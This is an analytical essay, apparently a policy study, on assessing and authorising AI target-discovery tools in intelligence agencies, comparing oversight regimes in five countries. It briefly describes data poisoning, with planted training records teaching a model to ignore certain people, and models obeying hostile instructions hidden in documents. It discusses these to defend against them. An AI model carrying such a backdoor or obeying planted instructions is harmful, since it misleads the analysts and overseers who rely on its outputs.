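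Some of Janjeva and colleagues' interviewees thought that training a tool was less intrusive than using it to reach a conclusion about someone in a live investigation. That seems partly right, since training need not produce a finding about anybody. Agencies can also argue that training a tool on personal data now will let them collect less later. Janjeva and colleagues take this argument seriously but say it would first require a way to measure the future reduction. Without one, an agency could make the same claim about almost any project. Agencies may also keep training data longer than operational data, because engineers need it to retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

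### What an error rate means in practice

Two measures of accuracy matter most for target discovery. Recall is the share of real targets that the tool finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are right. Powell and Oswald ask for both at several thresholds, a threshold being the score above which the software raises an alert. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets in the population. If the base rate is *p*, recall is *r*, and the tool wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else, then:

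precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose that a population of 50 million contains 2,000 real targets, a base rate of 1 in 25,000. Suppose also that properly checking one alert takes two hours and that an analyst works 1,600 hours a year. These figures and the three settings below are invented.

| Setting of the tool | Targets found | Targets missed | Wrong alerts | Alerts that are right | Analysts needed for a year |
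|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 | 1,800 | 200 | about 50,000 | 3.5% | 65 |
| Finds 90%, wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | 1,800 | 200 | about 500 | 78% | 3 |
| Finds 40%, wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 | 800 | 1,200 | about 500 | 62% | 2 |

Overall accuracy is a useless measure here. A supplier could truthfully advertise the first setting as 99.9 per cent accurate, but a tool that never raised an alert would be 99.996 per cent accurate. An assessor should instead use the base rate to calculate how many false alerts are acceptable. For at least half the alerts to be right at 90 per cent recall, the tool can wrongly flag no more than about 1 person in 28,000. The assessor can then ask whether anyone has shown that the tool stays within that limit.

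Raising the threshold often gives a result closer to the third row than to the second, which is the one a supplier would like to offer. Fewer innocent people are flagged, but more targets are missed. Earlier CETaS research, which Janjeva and colleagues cite, found that analysts regard a missed target as the most serious kind of error and accept more false alarms when time is short. Users will therefore want to lower the threshold in a crisis, when they have the least time to check the results. The approval should specify how far they may lower it and who has to agree.

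The number of analysts limits how much time an agency can spend on each alert. An agency with ten analysts could give each alert in the first row less than 20 minutes instead of two hours, so the human review that the Court of Justice requires would be hurried. If the agency cannot properly check the expected number of alerts, the assessor should insist on a higher threshold or more staff, or reject the tool.

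Proportionality is harder to settle with arithmetic. In the first row, analysts examine about 28 innocent people for every target they find. This might be acceptable if they only glance at records the agency already holds and lives are at risk. It would be very hard to defend if every alert led to a phone tap. The tool still has value despite its low precision, because it narrows 50 million people to about 52,000, among whom targets are roughly 870 times more common. But since 96 in 100 alerts are wrong, an alert is a reason to look at a file and can't by itself justify surveillance.

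People also disagree about whether an algorithm intrudes on privacy when it processes data that nobody reads. Some of Janjeva and colleagues' interviewees thought that a machine intrudes less than a person because, at first, no human knows what it processes. Others were less sure, and one would not let a computer do anything that a human was not allowed to do. The European courts treat the scan itself as an interference, so an assessor has to justify it even if nobody reads most of the results. Scale also matters. Computer Weekly's *AI in national security raises proportionality and privacy concerns*, a report on a CETaS event in 2025, warns that AI could let investigations cover far more people than was possible before.

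Assessing one tool at a time can miss this growth. Ten tools with the error rate in the first row could together produce half a million wrong alerts, even if each had passed its own assessment. Janjeva and colleagues suggest that agencies count their automated systems each year and map which ones feed into others. This would require few resources and would give later inspectors a starting point.

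### Why the figures are hard to trust

The table assumes that the error rates are known, but they are difficult to measure in intelligence work, largely because there are so few confirmed cases. If an agency has 20 known targets and the tool finds 18 of them, its measured recall is 90 per cent. With such a small sample, the true recall could easily be anywhere between 68 and 99 per cent. Among 2,000 targets, the tool might therefore miss between about 25 and about 630.

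To be 95 per cent confident that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester must run the tool on about 300,000 innocent people without a wrong alert. But a random sample of that size from the invented population would contain about 12 real targets, most of whom the agency may never have heard of. A good tool would flag about 11 of them. The tester would record these as mistakes and might reject a tool that was working well. The only way to find out whether the alerts were wrong is to investigate the people flagged, which is the kind of intrusion the test was supposed to justify.

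The known cases are also unrepresentative, because they are the people older methods caught. A tool can therefore score well by finding more people of the same kind. Opponents also change their behaviour, particularly after arrests show them what gave them away, so a pattern that matched last year's couriers may now mostly match innocent people, such as taxi drivers. Accuracy can also fall during use for reasons unrelated to evasion. Often nobody learns whether an alert was correct. If officers investigate and find nothing, the person may be innocent, may have given up the plan, or may have hidden it well.

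Several methods give limited evidence of how a tool will perform. Testers can train the model on older data and test it on newer data to get a rough idea of how quickly it goes out of date. They can also ask experienced officers to invent targets and plant their records in the test data, although this covers only the kinds of target that officers can imagine. The best evidence probably comes from a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live data beside the existing method and nobody acts on its alerts until the comparison is complete. The trial still processes real people's records, so it needs its own legal basis. A sensible first approval would therefore cover a short trial with a fixed end date, and the agency would need a second approval before relying on the results.

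Testers should report a range instead of a single figure, whichever method they use. An assessor will ask better questions after reading "recall between 68 and 99 per cent" than after reading "90 per cent".

### Unequal errors and tampering

An overall error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that a minority makes up a tenth of the invented population and receives half of the 50,000 wrong alerts. The tool then wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the minority and about 0.06 per cent of everyone else, a ninefold difference, while its overall rate is still 0.1 per cent. Powell and Oswald therefore ask testers to break results down by gender, ethnicity or other relevant characteristics, and to explain their choice of categories. However, an agency may not hold reliable data on ethnicity and would then have to collect more personal information to run the test.

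If a tool has the same recall and false alarm rate for two groups, its precision will still be lower for the group with the smaller share of real targets, because precision depends on that share as well as on the error rates. An agency therefore has to decide whether equal error rates or equal precision matters more for the tool's stated purpose. For a tool that leads to intrusive checks, equal false alarm rates are usually the better choice, since the false alarm rate measures an innocent person's chance of coming under suspicion.

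The US Intelligence Community framework distinguishes deliberate bias from "undesired" bias. Agencies introduce deliberate bias when, for instance, they choose data that focus on foreign targets and keep Americans' information to a minimum. Staff are supposed to look for undesired bias, which makes the analysis less reliable or harms people's rights. The distinction is sound, but it lets each agency decide which of its own biases are desired, so agencies should also record the deliberate ones.

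Tampering needs its own tests because a standard accuracy test may not reveal it. In data poisoning, an adversary plants records in the training data so that the model learns, for example, to ignore anyone who uses a particular shipping agent. The model performs normally on everyone else. Powell and Oswald's card has space for reports of red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an enemy would, and for evidence that the developers followed security standards. But one government interviewee told them that companies tend to do other testing well but may overlook security, and that the tools for checking security needed far more research. Many of the relevant security standards were still drafts in 2023. For now, knowing where the training data came from is probably as good a protection against poisoning as any test of the finished model.

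### Assessing a supplier's model before purchase

With a commercial model, the agency may not be able to find out where the data came from. One official whom Powell and Oswald interviewed called the origin of the data the "biggest issue" with outside suppliers. Some suppliers don't disclose it because they want to protect trade secrets, and others because they worry about copyright. A supplier may also have bought parts of the system from companies the agency has never dealt with.

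Under the system card, the agency and supplier separately trace the origin of the data, the hardware, the computing power, each model and the finished system, and name the organisation responsible for each stage of development. Ideally, at least one person at the supplier has a security clearance and can discuss a sensitive use openly. If the supplier will not provide the information, the agency fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

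The agency has most bargaining power before it signs. Powell and Oswald suggest contract clauses that would:

- allow audits and spot checks, with the supplier's code held by a trusted third party if necessary;
- require the supplier to report and repair faults, and preserve a copy of the system as it was when any harm occurred;
- make the supplier disclose other customers who might raise security concerns;
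- limit how far the supplier may use the agency's data to improve its product.

A refusal to reveal the source of the training data should count as a red flag for a tool that scores people, because the agency can't rule out poisoned, unlawful or badly skewed data. It need not count as one for a translation tool, since a linguist can check the output directly.

The British government's catalogue entry for the scheme, *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, acknowledges that the scheme needs considerable expertise and staff and relies on suppliers who may withhold information. Hiring outside testers is only a partial solution, because various factors limit both the supply of such services and the demand for them, as a later CETaS paper found.

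In the United States, section 3334m of title 50 of the US Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to set minimum documentation requirements for purchased AI and guidelines for enforcing performance targets through contracts. The intelligence community's chief AI officer must also set standards for a secure computing environment in which agencies can test models before they buy them. An agency with such an environment can run a supplier's model on its own classified data without showing the data to the supplier. This gives the agency accuracy figures that apply to its own work, so it does not have to rely on the supplier's figures, although it does not reveal what data the model was trained on.

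### Recording limits and deciding who signs

Whoever approves a tool needs to know the weaknesses that testing found. Developers already write "model cards", short documents that describe a model's purpose, data and known limits. One official told Powell and Oswald that people can just write an opinion on a card, and that suppliers tend to use it to promote their product. Powell and Oswald want evidence for every claim and a clear separation between the people who fill in the card and those who judge it. GCHQ already does some of this with Bailo, a central store for model cards in which each model needs a technical and a policy review.

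It is less clear who should give the final approval. One interviewee proposed a board of technical, legal and ethical specialists to advise a single senior officer. Others doubted that such boards could review every system, and approvers may be reluctant to accept responsibility for something that no single person fully understands. It is still better for one named officer to decide on the board's advice, because sharing responsibility among board members can leave no one accountable. The officer's approval should state the permitted uses, the range of thresholds, the largest number of alerts that staff can handle and its expiry date.

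Most interviewees did not see independent oversight bodies as integral to the process, though some thought that commissioners might need to see the results. This is a weakness in the scheme, because an agency that wants a tool, has already spent money on it and also judges the evidence will find it easy to accept one more risk. Powell and Oswald recognise the danger of agencies assessing their own work and mention secondments from industry as one possible check, but a specialist seconded from the industry that sells such tools is hardly a neutral judge.

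American intelligence agencies had identified these questions by 2020, but their framework from that year committed them to little. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Releases Artificial Intelligence Principles and Framework* (2020) announced it in July, after John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence and now head of the CIA, had approved it. The framework requires every system to be tested for accuracy before deployment. Most of the rest consists of questions that staff must ask, such as how much information they need at minimum to approve a tool and whether the person who receives a complaint has the authority to stop it. The framework does not answer these questions and describes itself as "not a checklist".

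The framework has nevertheless lasted, and the US Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page currently lists it as the "Super Intelligence Ethics Framework". It began as voluntary guidance but now has some indirect legal force, because the law requires the Director's AI policies to be consistent with it or its successor.

### When nobody can list the uses in advance

All of these steps begin with a stated purpose, and a general-purpose language model does not have one. An analyst might ask it to summarise 40 reports on a smuggling network, then ask which person in them is most likely to be the courier. The second request is a form of target discovery, but she has not set a threshold for it and nobody has measured the model's error rate on that question.

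*Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, distinguishes a model from a system built around it, which has its own interface, data sources and safety filters. One model can underlie many systems with very different risks. Specialists can therefore test the model once for general weaknesses, such as inventing facts or following hostile instructions hidden in a document, while the agency tests each system on the job it will do. RUSI uses the term "third-party evaluation" for an assessment of a model's capabilities, safety or security by an organisation separate from its developer. Such an evaluation can save agencies from repeating the same work, but it can't show whether a summary of an agency's own reports will omit evidence that clears a suspect.

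Testing a model's summaries takes people and time. The agency could take several hundred old reports, have experienced analysts mark the facts that a good summary must contain, and count how often the model omits or distorts them. It would need to repeat the test with differently worded requests, because a small change in wording can change the answer. The American statute calls for test standards across common uses, but its examples are translation and the detection and recognition of objects, for which a right answer is fairly easy to define. Judging a draft assessment is much harder, since two competent analysts may disagree about what it should say.

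Agencies can also limit what the model can do, which is probably more reliable than trying to predict what users will ask. They can approve it only for a list of tested tasks, deny it access to bulk datasets, and block requests to rank or identify people unless that use has passed a separate assessment. Analysts will find ways around some of these limits, but they cannot use the model to search travel records for suspects if it has no access to those records.

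The rules on training data also fit language models badly. Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, points out that US intelligence law treats information as something an agency holds in a database, whereas a neural network encodes features of its training data as patterns. An official generally can't find and delete a record in a trained model as she could in a database. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance that applied the existing rules to these models for the first time, which Feldman considers an important first step. According to a published summary, *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community*, an agency "acquires" a model when it hosts or uses it in a way that differs from what is available to the public. The guidance also covers changes to the model, prompts and outputs, so it applies when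 an analyst types somebody's name into a prompt.

How an agency obtains a model affects how long a test stays valid. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the agency can download a copy, test it on classified data and keep using that version. It may not know what data the developer trained it on, however. A closed model is available only through the developer's interface, and the developer can update it overnight. Unless the contract fixes the version, or requires notice and a new test before each change, the agency may soon be relying on a model that nobody there has assessed.

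## Approval by an outside body before use

An agency that tests its own tools also decides how much risk to accept, so several countries require an independent body to approve intrusive powers before the agency uses them. In Britain, Canada and the Netherlands this body usually reviews a minister's decision, and in Germany it reviews an order from the head of the foreign intelligence service. All four bodies work in secret and can stop an operation before it begins. But their approval mostly covers the collection or keeping of data, so an agency can often run a new algorithm on data it already holds without asking again.

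### What the approving body sees and decides

The process begins with a written application from the agency. The European Court of Human Rights requires details such as the purpose and the types of selectors. Murray and colleagues also want the application to give enough facts for a judge to assess the need, and to show why traditional methods would be inadequate. They also want it to assess the likely effect on free expression, association and discrimination as well as privacy. Human rights law does not expressly require this assessment, but it is hard to see how anybody could judge proportionality without something similar.

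The people whose records an agency wants do not know about its application and cannot object, so the approving body hears only the agency's case. Murray and colleagues worry about "case hardening", in which judges and officials who hear only from intelligence officers gradually come to think like them. They suggest appointing security-cleared advocates to argue against applications, as Sweden's privacy representative does, and hiring staff who have challenged the state before. Hiring such people can be difficult because the agencies often do the vetting. In Britain, the human rights professional chosen as head of investigations at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office did not get security clearance, reportedly because of his "previous work and associations". Murray and colleagues propose that the tribunal for surveillance complaints review such refusals.

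An advocate would be particularly useful when the application involves an algorithm. A judge who has approved hundreds of phone taps knows what to ask about them, but may not think to ask how many innocent people a model will flag, or whether anyone tested it on data like the agency's own.

How strict the approval is also depends on the legal test. Some bodies decide for themselves whether an operation is necessary and proportionate. Others ask only whether the minister could reasonably have thought so, which makes it easier for a weak application to pass.

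### Britain's double lock

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister must first conclude that a warrant is proportionate and necessary for a purpose such as national security. A judicial commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews those conclusions. This arrangement is called the "double lock" because the agency normally cannot act until both have agreed.

The commissioner must apply the principles that a court would use in judicial review, the procedure for challenging official decisions. In human rights cases, British courts examine proportionality as well as rationality, so the test is stricter than the check for irrationality alone that critics of the original bill feared. The commissioners' 2018 guidance is a better reason for concern. According to Murray and colleagues, the commissioners promise there to allow ministers a "very wide margin of judgment" over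 legitimate ways of pursuing national security and foreign policy priorities.

Murray and colleagues accept that ministers should choose the priorities. They object to judges deferring to ministers on whether a particular activity is a threat that justifies bulk powers, or on the means of dealing with it. They are right about the means, at least for algorithms. A minister may well know better than a judge how much effort Britain should put into catching foreign spies, but he has no special insight into whether a model that scores every airline passenger is a good way to find them. That depends on error rates, which a judge with technical advice can assess just as well.

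A commissioner who refuses a warrant must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to reconsider the application, unless the Investigatory Powers Commissioner made the refusal. In urgent cases a minister can issue some warrants immediately, but a judicial commissioner must review them within three working days. If the judicial commissioner refuses to approve a warrant, it ends, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it has collected.

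### Dataset warrants and the lighter regime

The same two people must approve most of the bulk datasets that British agencies keep. Computerworld's *UK intelligence agencies seek to weaken data protection safeguards*, published in 2023, lists six categories of bulk dataset: law enforcement or intelligence, travel, communications, finance, population and commercial data.

An agency can ask for a specific warrant for one dataset, or a class warrant for every dataset of a described kind. A warrant to examine the data must state the operational purposes for which analysts may do so. The law rules out a class warrant for some sensitive material, including health records, and for datasets that raise "novel or contentious issues". But those issues must arise from the nature of the dataset or the circumstances of its creation, so a new method of analysing an ordinary dataset does not count, however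 contentious the method is.

By 2023 the agencies were complaining that the system was too burdensome for data that anyone could find online. Computerworld's examples include news articles, academic papers, podcasts and material from video-sharing sites. Data scientists who wanted to train models on standard public datasets had to wait months for warrants. David Anderson, a senior barrister and member of the House of Lords who reviewed the Act for the government, heard that some of these scientists were leaving in frustration.

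Anderson (2023), in *Independent Review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, conditionally endorsed a lighter regime for datasets in which people have a low or no expectation of privacy. Computerworld reported that he did not want the agencies to decide alone which datasets qualified. The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International had opposed any weakening of the safeguards when the review began, and Liberty called the existing ones "totally ineffective".

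Parliament created the lighter regime in 2024 as Part 7A of the Act, and *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), the code that governs it, appeared the following June. The head of the agency now authorises these datasets instead of a minister. A judicial commissioner has a much narrower role than before, reviewing whether the dataset carries a low expectation of privacy but not whether keeping it is proportionate. The commissioner considers factors such as whether the people concerned published the data themselves and how widely known it already is. The commissioner can also approve a whole category of datasets, and the agency may then add datasets that fit it without returning to the commissioner.

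The agencies' complaint was fair. Requiring a minister and a judge to consider a collection of old news articles does little to protect privacy and takes time they could spend on more sensitive data, such as passenger lists. The weakness of the new regime is that each dataset is judged separately, although linking harmless records can itself intrude on privacy. A commissioner who approves a list of company directors, a set of public social media posts and a local newspaper archive at different times might never learn that the agency intends to combine them.

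The 2024 Act did tighten control in one area, by requiring a warrant under the full double lock when an agency wants to examine a bulk dataset that stays on another organisation's computers. Without this requirement, an agency could avoid the dataset rules by leaving the data where it was. Agencies that buy data present a similar problem elsewhere. The Berlin think tank interface found that none of the European jurisdictions it studied had a coherent law covering commercially sourced data from acquisition to deletion. It wants new warrant requirements, and rules that take effect before an agency signs a contract, especially where the agency and a company are testing new technology together.

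### Canada's Intelligence Commissioner and the dataset rules

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, has reviewed decisions by ministers and some senior officials since 2019. He approves certain activities of the country's signals intelligence agency and several steps in how the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS) handles datasets. He sees the record the decision-maker relied on, except for cabinet secrets, and normally has 30 days to decide whether the decision-maker's conclusions are reasonable. If he does not approve, the authorisation has no effect. He can approve part of an application and reject the rest, and he publishes his decisions with the secret passages removed.

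The dataset rules followed a 2016 Federal Court judgment against CSIS's data-analysis programme, written by Simon Noël, who became Intelligence Commissioner in 2022. They divide datasets by the people in them:

- For datasets mainly about Canadians or people in Canada, the minister decides which classes CSIS may collect and the Commissioner reviews that decision. CSIS then has a limited period to evaluate each dataset. To keep it longer, it needs the minister's approval and the permission of a Federal Court judge.
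- For datasets mainly about foreigners abroad, the minister or an official he designates authorises CSIS to keep the data, and the Commissioner must approve.
- Publicly available datasets need no outside approval, although internal rules apply.

Canadian law makes an unusually clear distinction between a "query", which is a search about a particular person or organisation, and "exploitation", which is computational analysis meant to produce intelligence that would not otherwise be apparent. Target discovery fits the second definition fairly well. Once CSIS has permission to keep a Canadian dataset, its designated staff may do either if it is strictly necessary for their security work. They do not need another approval to go from looking up names to running a model over everyone in the dataset.

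The Federal Court judge has some opportunity to raise the issue, because CSIS must point out any privacy concern it considers exceptional or novel, and the judge can attach conditions. This works if CSIS already knows what it will do with the data, but it does not help with a method invented two years later.

### The Dutch board and the German council

The Netherlands created a separate approval board, the TIB, under its intelligence law of 2017. It has three members, at least two of whom must have long experience as judges, and in practice the third has been a technical expert. A minister first gives permission to use a power such as hacking or interception. The TIB then decides whether that permission is lawful, including whether the operation is necessary, proportionate and as targeted as possible. If the TIB rejects it, the permission lapses. The agency can submit a better application.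 Since July 2024, the government has also been able to appeal against some refusals to the country's highest administrative court.

The Dutch law comes closest of the four to requiring approval for analysis itself. Under its original terms, an agency needs ministerial permission, and therefore the TIB's agreement, to run automated analysis on metadata it already holds from bulk interception if the aim is to identify people or organisations. The same analysis of a bulk dataset from another source does not generally need this permission. A temporary law of 2024 has also moved some of the TIB's work to supervision during use.

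Germany's Independent Control Council, which supervises the foreign intelligence service (BND), began work in 2022, after the Federal Constitutional Court found the oversight of foreign surveillance inadequate. Its judicial branch consists of six judges from the country's highest civil and administrative courts, whom a parliamentary panel elects for 12 years. Legal and technical staff in its administrative branch inspect the BND's work.

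Before the BND starts a strategic surveillance measure, its head must issue an order stating the measure's purpose, subject, geographic focus, duration and reasons. The Council's judges check whether the order is lawful, and the order lapses if they find it unlawful. In an emergency, one judge can make a provisional check so that the BND can begin. The order does not have to list the ordinary search terms, which the administrative branch can inspect later. It also does not have to describe the software that will rank or link the results.

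| | Britain | Canada | Netherlands | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | Minister, or agency head for low-privacy datasets | Minister or designated official | Minister | Head of the BND |
| Who approves | Judicial commissioner | Intelligence Commissioner, or a Federal Court judge for keeping Canadian datasets | TIB | Judges of the Independent Control Council |
| Main test | Judicial review principles, including proportionality | Whether the conclusions are reasonable | Lawfulness, including proportionality | Lawfulness, including proportionality |
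| What the approval covers | Data and operational purpose | Type of dataset and how long it may be kept | Use of a power, including some analysis of metadata | Purpose, subject and region |
| Approval of the algorithm itself | No | No | Only indirectly | No |

Among the countries compared here, France is the exception, because its rules for scanning networks require an outside opinion on the algorithm.

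### New methods on old data

Suppose an agency holds ten years of travel records for counter-terrorism. At first, its analysts look up the journeys of people they already suspect. Later, its engineers train a model on the records of past suspects and use it to score every traveller. The data and the purpose are the same, but the agency now assesses millions of people whose records it had previously only stored.

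In Britain, this change would not in itself require a new dataset warrant. The commissioner might learn of it when the warrant is renewed, but the 2024 Act extended the ordinary dataset warrant from six months to a year. Under Canadian law, the scoring would count as exploitation, which the existing permission already allows. In the Netherlands, the need for new approval would depend on where the records came from. The German procedure concerns intercepted communications, but it too would not require a new order for a new model if the purpose, subject and region stayed the same.

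Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a study of the British position, on 3 November 2026. The study concludes that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps, and that exemptions from data protection, human rights and equality rules remove other protections. In a summary, *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*, the group argues that AI encourages agencies to collect more data and to predict threats instead of investigating known ones. It adds that models can learn from data and retain information, which undermines safeguards that legislators wrote for earlier technology. The group wants stronger safeguards and outright bans on some uses, especially in automated decision-making.

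The study is much better evidence about the law than about what the agencies do. British freedom of information law does not give the public access to the agencies' records, so Privacy International relied on official speeches, police practice and the experience of other countries, and it acknowledges that it extrapolated. Its claim in an accompanying essay that British agencies use AI "with few guardrails or consequences" goes further than this evidence supports, because an agency may have strict internal rules that outsiders cannot read. The gap in the approval procedure can be established without knowing the agencies' secret practice, because the Act sets out what a warrant must cover.

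The government thinks the Act works. A week after the study appeared, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, told IPCO's conference for the Act's tenth anniversary that the idea behind the Act had "stood the test of time" and that the Commissioner was "no rubber stamp" (*Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*, 2026). He also said that the Commissioner and his office make sure "every single move" is necessary, proportionate and lawful. The last claim is too generous as a description of prior approval, since a commissioner does not see each dataset that an agency adds to an approved category. It is more plausible if it also covers later inspection.

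The Commissioner, Brian Leveson, has been more cautious about the technology. Computer Weekly reported him as saying in 2025 that his office faced "new and growing challenges" and that AI in particular was transforming the public authorities the office oversees. Anderson had written in 2023 that the agencies must follow strong ethical and oversight frameworks when they use AI with their investigatory powers. Neither man called for a warrant for each algorithm.

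There are reasonable arguments against such a warrant. The agency must already show that examining a dataset is proportionate, and a commissioner can ask how it will carry out the examination. Engineers adjust models constantly, so sending every adjustment to a judge would soon overwhelm her with trivial applications. Inspectors can also examine a model once it is in use, when there is more to see.

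A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. It could require an agency to get fresh approval when it first scores people it previously only searched by name, links previously separate datasets, or trains a model on personal data for a new purpose. Routine retraining would not need approval unless it substantially changed the error rate or the number of people flagged. The application could include the questions that Janjeva and colleagues propose for internal assessments, so the judge would at least see the expected number of wrong alerts. The rule would cause some delay when the agency makes major changes to how it uses data, but not when it makes small ones.

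### One body or two

If judges begin to approve algorithms, it matters more whether their own colleagues later inspect the results. Murray and colleagues want a "bright line" between approval and supervision. They cite the Canadian inquiry into the case of Maher Arar, whom the United States sent to Syria, where he was tortured. The inquiry stressed that reviewers should be independent of the activities they review, because someone who gave prior approval may be reluctant to criticise what followed. In Canada, the Intelligence Commissioner now gives approval and a separate agency carries out reviews. The Netherlands also has separate bodies for the two functions.

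Britain and Germany each put approval and inspection in one institution. The German Council separates them more clearly, since its judges approve and its administrative branch does most of the inspecting. This resembles the firewall that Murray and colleagues would accept. But both branches belong to one authority with one president, so a serious mistake by the judges would also embarrass the inspectors' employer.

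Separate bodies can interpret the same law differently, so one may permit an agency to do something the other considers unlawful. They also compete for the few specialists who understand both machine learning and intelligence work and can pass the vetting. A small country might find enough of these specialists for only one good technical team.

For algorithms, a single institution with a real firewall between its judges and its inspectors is probably still the better choice, because the judges can learn from the inspectors. It would need at least one outside check, which could be a court or parliamentary committee that examines a sample of cases in which inspectors found fault with something the judges had approved. If there were no such cases over several years, that would be a reason to look more closely.

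### What refusal rates show

Supporters and critics of prior approval both cite refusal rates. The Dutch TIB found roughly one application in 20 unlawful in its first year. British judicial commissioners refuse fewer than one in 100. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner decides only about a dozen cases a year, too few for a refusal rate to mean much, because a single refusal would change it by around eight percentage points.

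A low refusal rate can result from careful screening before submission or from careless review afterwards. Suppose two agencies each draft 1,000 applications, of which 100 are unlawful. In the first, lawyers withdraw 90 of the unlawful applications before submission, and an attentive judge refuses nine of the remaining ten. In the second, lawyers withdraw none, and a careless judge refuses only ten of the 100. The refusal rate is about 1 per cent in both, but one unlawful operation goes ahead in the first agency and 90 in the second.

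The first agency's lawyers may be so careful because a judge will review their applications. Agencies learn what a judge will accept and stop asking for anything else, which is a success, but they may also learn which wording gets an application through. The figures don't show either effect. A high rejection rate is also hard to interpret, since it could reflect a strict body, a badly drafted law or an agency that is still learning the rules. The Dutch figure comes from the board's first year, when all of these were possible.

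British oversight officials told a workshop held by Murray and colleagues in 2018 that they authorised about 12,000 applications a year, including many that did not come from intelligence agencies. Shared among 15 commissioners, that would be 800 each, or three or four every working day. That leaves time to read a routine application properly, but not to examine an unfamiliar model without technical help. The Act provides for a panel of technical advisers whom the commissioners can consult.

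More useful statistics would include how many applications an agency changed or withdrew after a judge's questions, and how often inspectors later found that an approved application was wrong or incomplete. The second figure matters because judges depend on what the agency tells them. In 2019 it emerged that British commissioners had approved warrants for MI5, the domestic security service, without knowing about serious failures in how it stored and deleted data. A stricter legal test would not have revealed those failures, because the information was not in the applications.

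### Reforms in late 2026

Germany faces the nearest deadline. In October 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parts of the law on intercepting communications between Germany and other countries to detect cyber threats were unconstitutional, partly because independent oversight was inadequate. It let the rules stand until 31 December 2026 at the latest. One possible solution is to transfer approval of this surveillance from the G10 Commission to the Independent Control Council, whose judges serve full time. The coalition that took office in 2025 also agreed to fundamentally revise intelligence law. Parliament could use that revision to require approval for automated analysis, though the court's ruling does not oblige it to do so.

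In the Netherlands, the temporary law of 2024 is due to lapse in mid-2028, and the government intends to replace it with a broader revision of the 2017 law. The revision will have to settle whether the TIB keeps its role in approving the analysis of intercepted metadata. If the TIB loses that role, the Netherlands will lose the provision that comes closest to requiring advance approval of target discovery.

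Britain has no comparable deadline. Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* summarises the government's response to a September 2026 report on AI by Parliament's human rights committee. The government did not commit to an AI bill or a statutory oversight body, and said it would keep the existing framework under review. So for now, a British commissioner has to ask which model an agency will run on an approved dataset.

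## France's network-scanning algorithms from design to deletion

In France, an outside body examines the algorithm before an intelligence service can use it to scan networks. Article L. 851-3 of the Internal Security Code allows software to scan metadata on the networks of telecommunications operators and internet companies for patterns that suggest a threat. This is a form of target discovery because it starts from a pattern of behaviour, whereas other French surveillance techniques start from a person, even one whose name is not yet known.

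The outside body is the CNCTR (*Commission nationale de contrôle des techniques de renseignement*), an independent commission that oversees French surveillance. Its nine members are four parliamentarians, four senior judges and one specialist in electronic communications. A separate body, the GIC (*groupement interministériel de contrôle*), runs the algorithms and reports to the prime minister. Parliament rewrote Article L. 851-3 in August 2026, and the current rules are in *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026).

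### Design and authorisation

Six specialised services can request an algorithm. They include the foreign and domestic intelligence services and the financial intelligence unit, Tracfin. Their officers describe behaviour they know from past cases, and engineers turn the descriptions into parameters that software can look for. A hypothetical algorithm might look for a group of phones that call only each other and all go silent on the same day.

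The CNCTR takes part early on, although no law requires this. In *Avis*, an opinion for the French Senate's law committee, Jourda (2026) reports that the commission studies the planned settings and discusses them repeatedly with the GIC and the service. These exchanges can change the model as well as its settings.

The service then applies to the prime minister, who decides after receiving the CNCTR's opinion. The full commission considers a first application and has 30 days to give its opinion, or 45 if the algorithm will use full web addresses. Until August 2026 it had 72 hours, after which the law treated its silence as an opinion. According to Jourda, the commission did not meet that deadline for algorithms because they were too complex, so the longer period mostly brings the law into line with practice.

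The CNCTR's opinion does not bind the prime minister, but if he overrules a negative one, the GIC cannot start the algorithm until the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, has ruled on the authorisation. Since August 2026 the same applies if the CNCTR misses its deadline for a first application. The government cannot claim urgency to avoid the wait. Together these rules come close to the binding review that the EU Court of Justice requires for automated analysis.

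However, the Code's general rule gives the court only 24 hours to decide, while an algorithm takes about 18 months to design. The judges would have to rely heavily on the CNCTR's reasons for objecting, and the commission might not have given any if it had run out of time.

The CNCTR also gives its opinion on a design that it helped to shape, and critics say that Britain's commissioners similarly judge their own work. Early involvement is probably worth this drawback, because someone who first saw the software after 18 months of work could reject it but could hardly ask for a different approach. As a reasonable precaution, at least one person who had no part in the earlier discussions could examine the finished design.

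### Running the scan

The first authorisation lasts two months, and each renewal lasts four. While an authorisation is in force, the GIC receives the metadata and runs the software. The original plan was to place probes directly on operators' networks, but the government chose a central system instead. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, cites the CNCTR's explanation of that choice. The commission regards centralisation as an essential technical safeguard because it keeps the intelligence services away from the data.

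Under this arrangement, one government office, the GIC, also receives metadata about a great many people whom nobody suspects. The GIC is part of the prime minister's administration, and the prime minister signs the authorisations, so separating it from the intelligence services protects the public from those services but not from the government as a whole. Protection from the government depends on the CNCTR.

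The commission has "permanent, complete and direct" access to the algorithms. Since August 2026, that access has expressly included the data they scan, whereas the old text covered only the data collected after an alert. The commission must also be told of every change to an algorithm or its parameters, and it can make recommendations.

Data that the software does not flag must be destroyed immediately. The services cannot see any of the scanned data unless they obtain a further authorisation after an alert. Jourda adds that the ban covers only the copy the algorithm uses. A service can still obtain some of the same records through another surveillance technique that it has permission to use.

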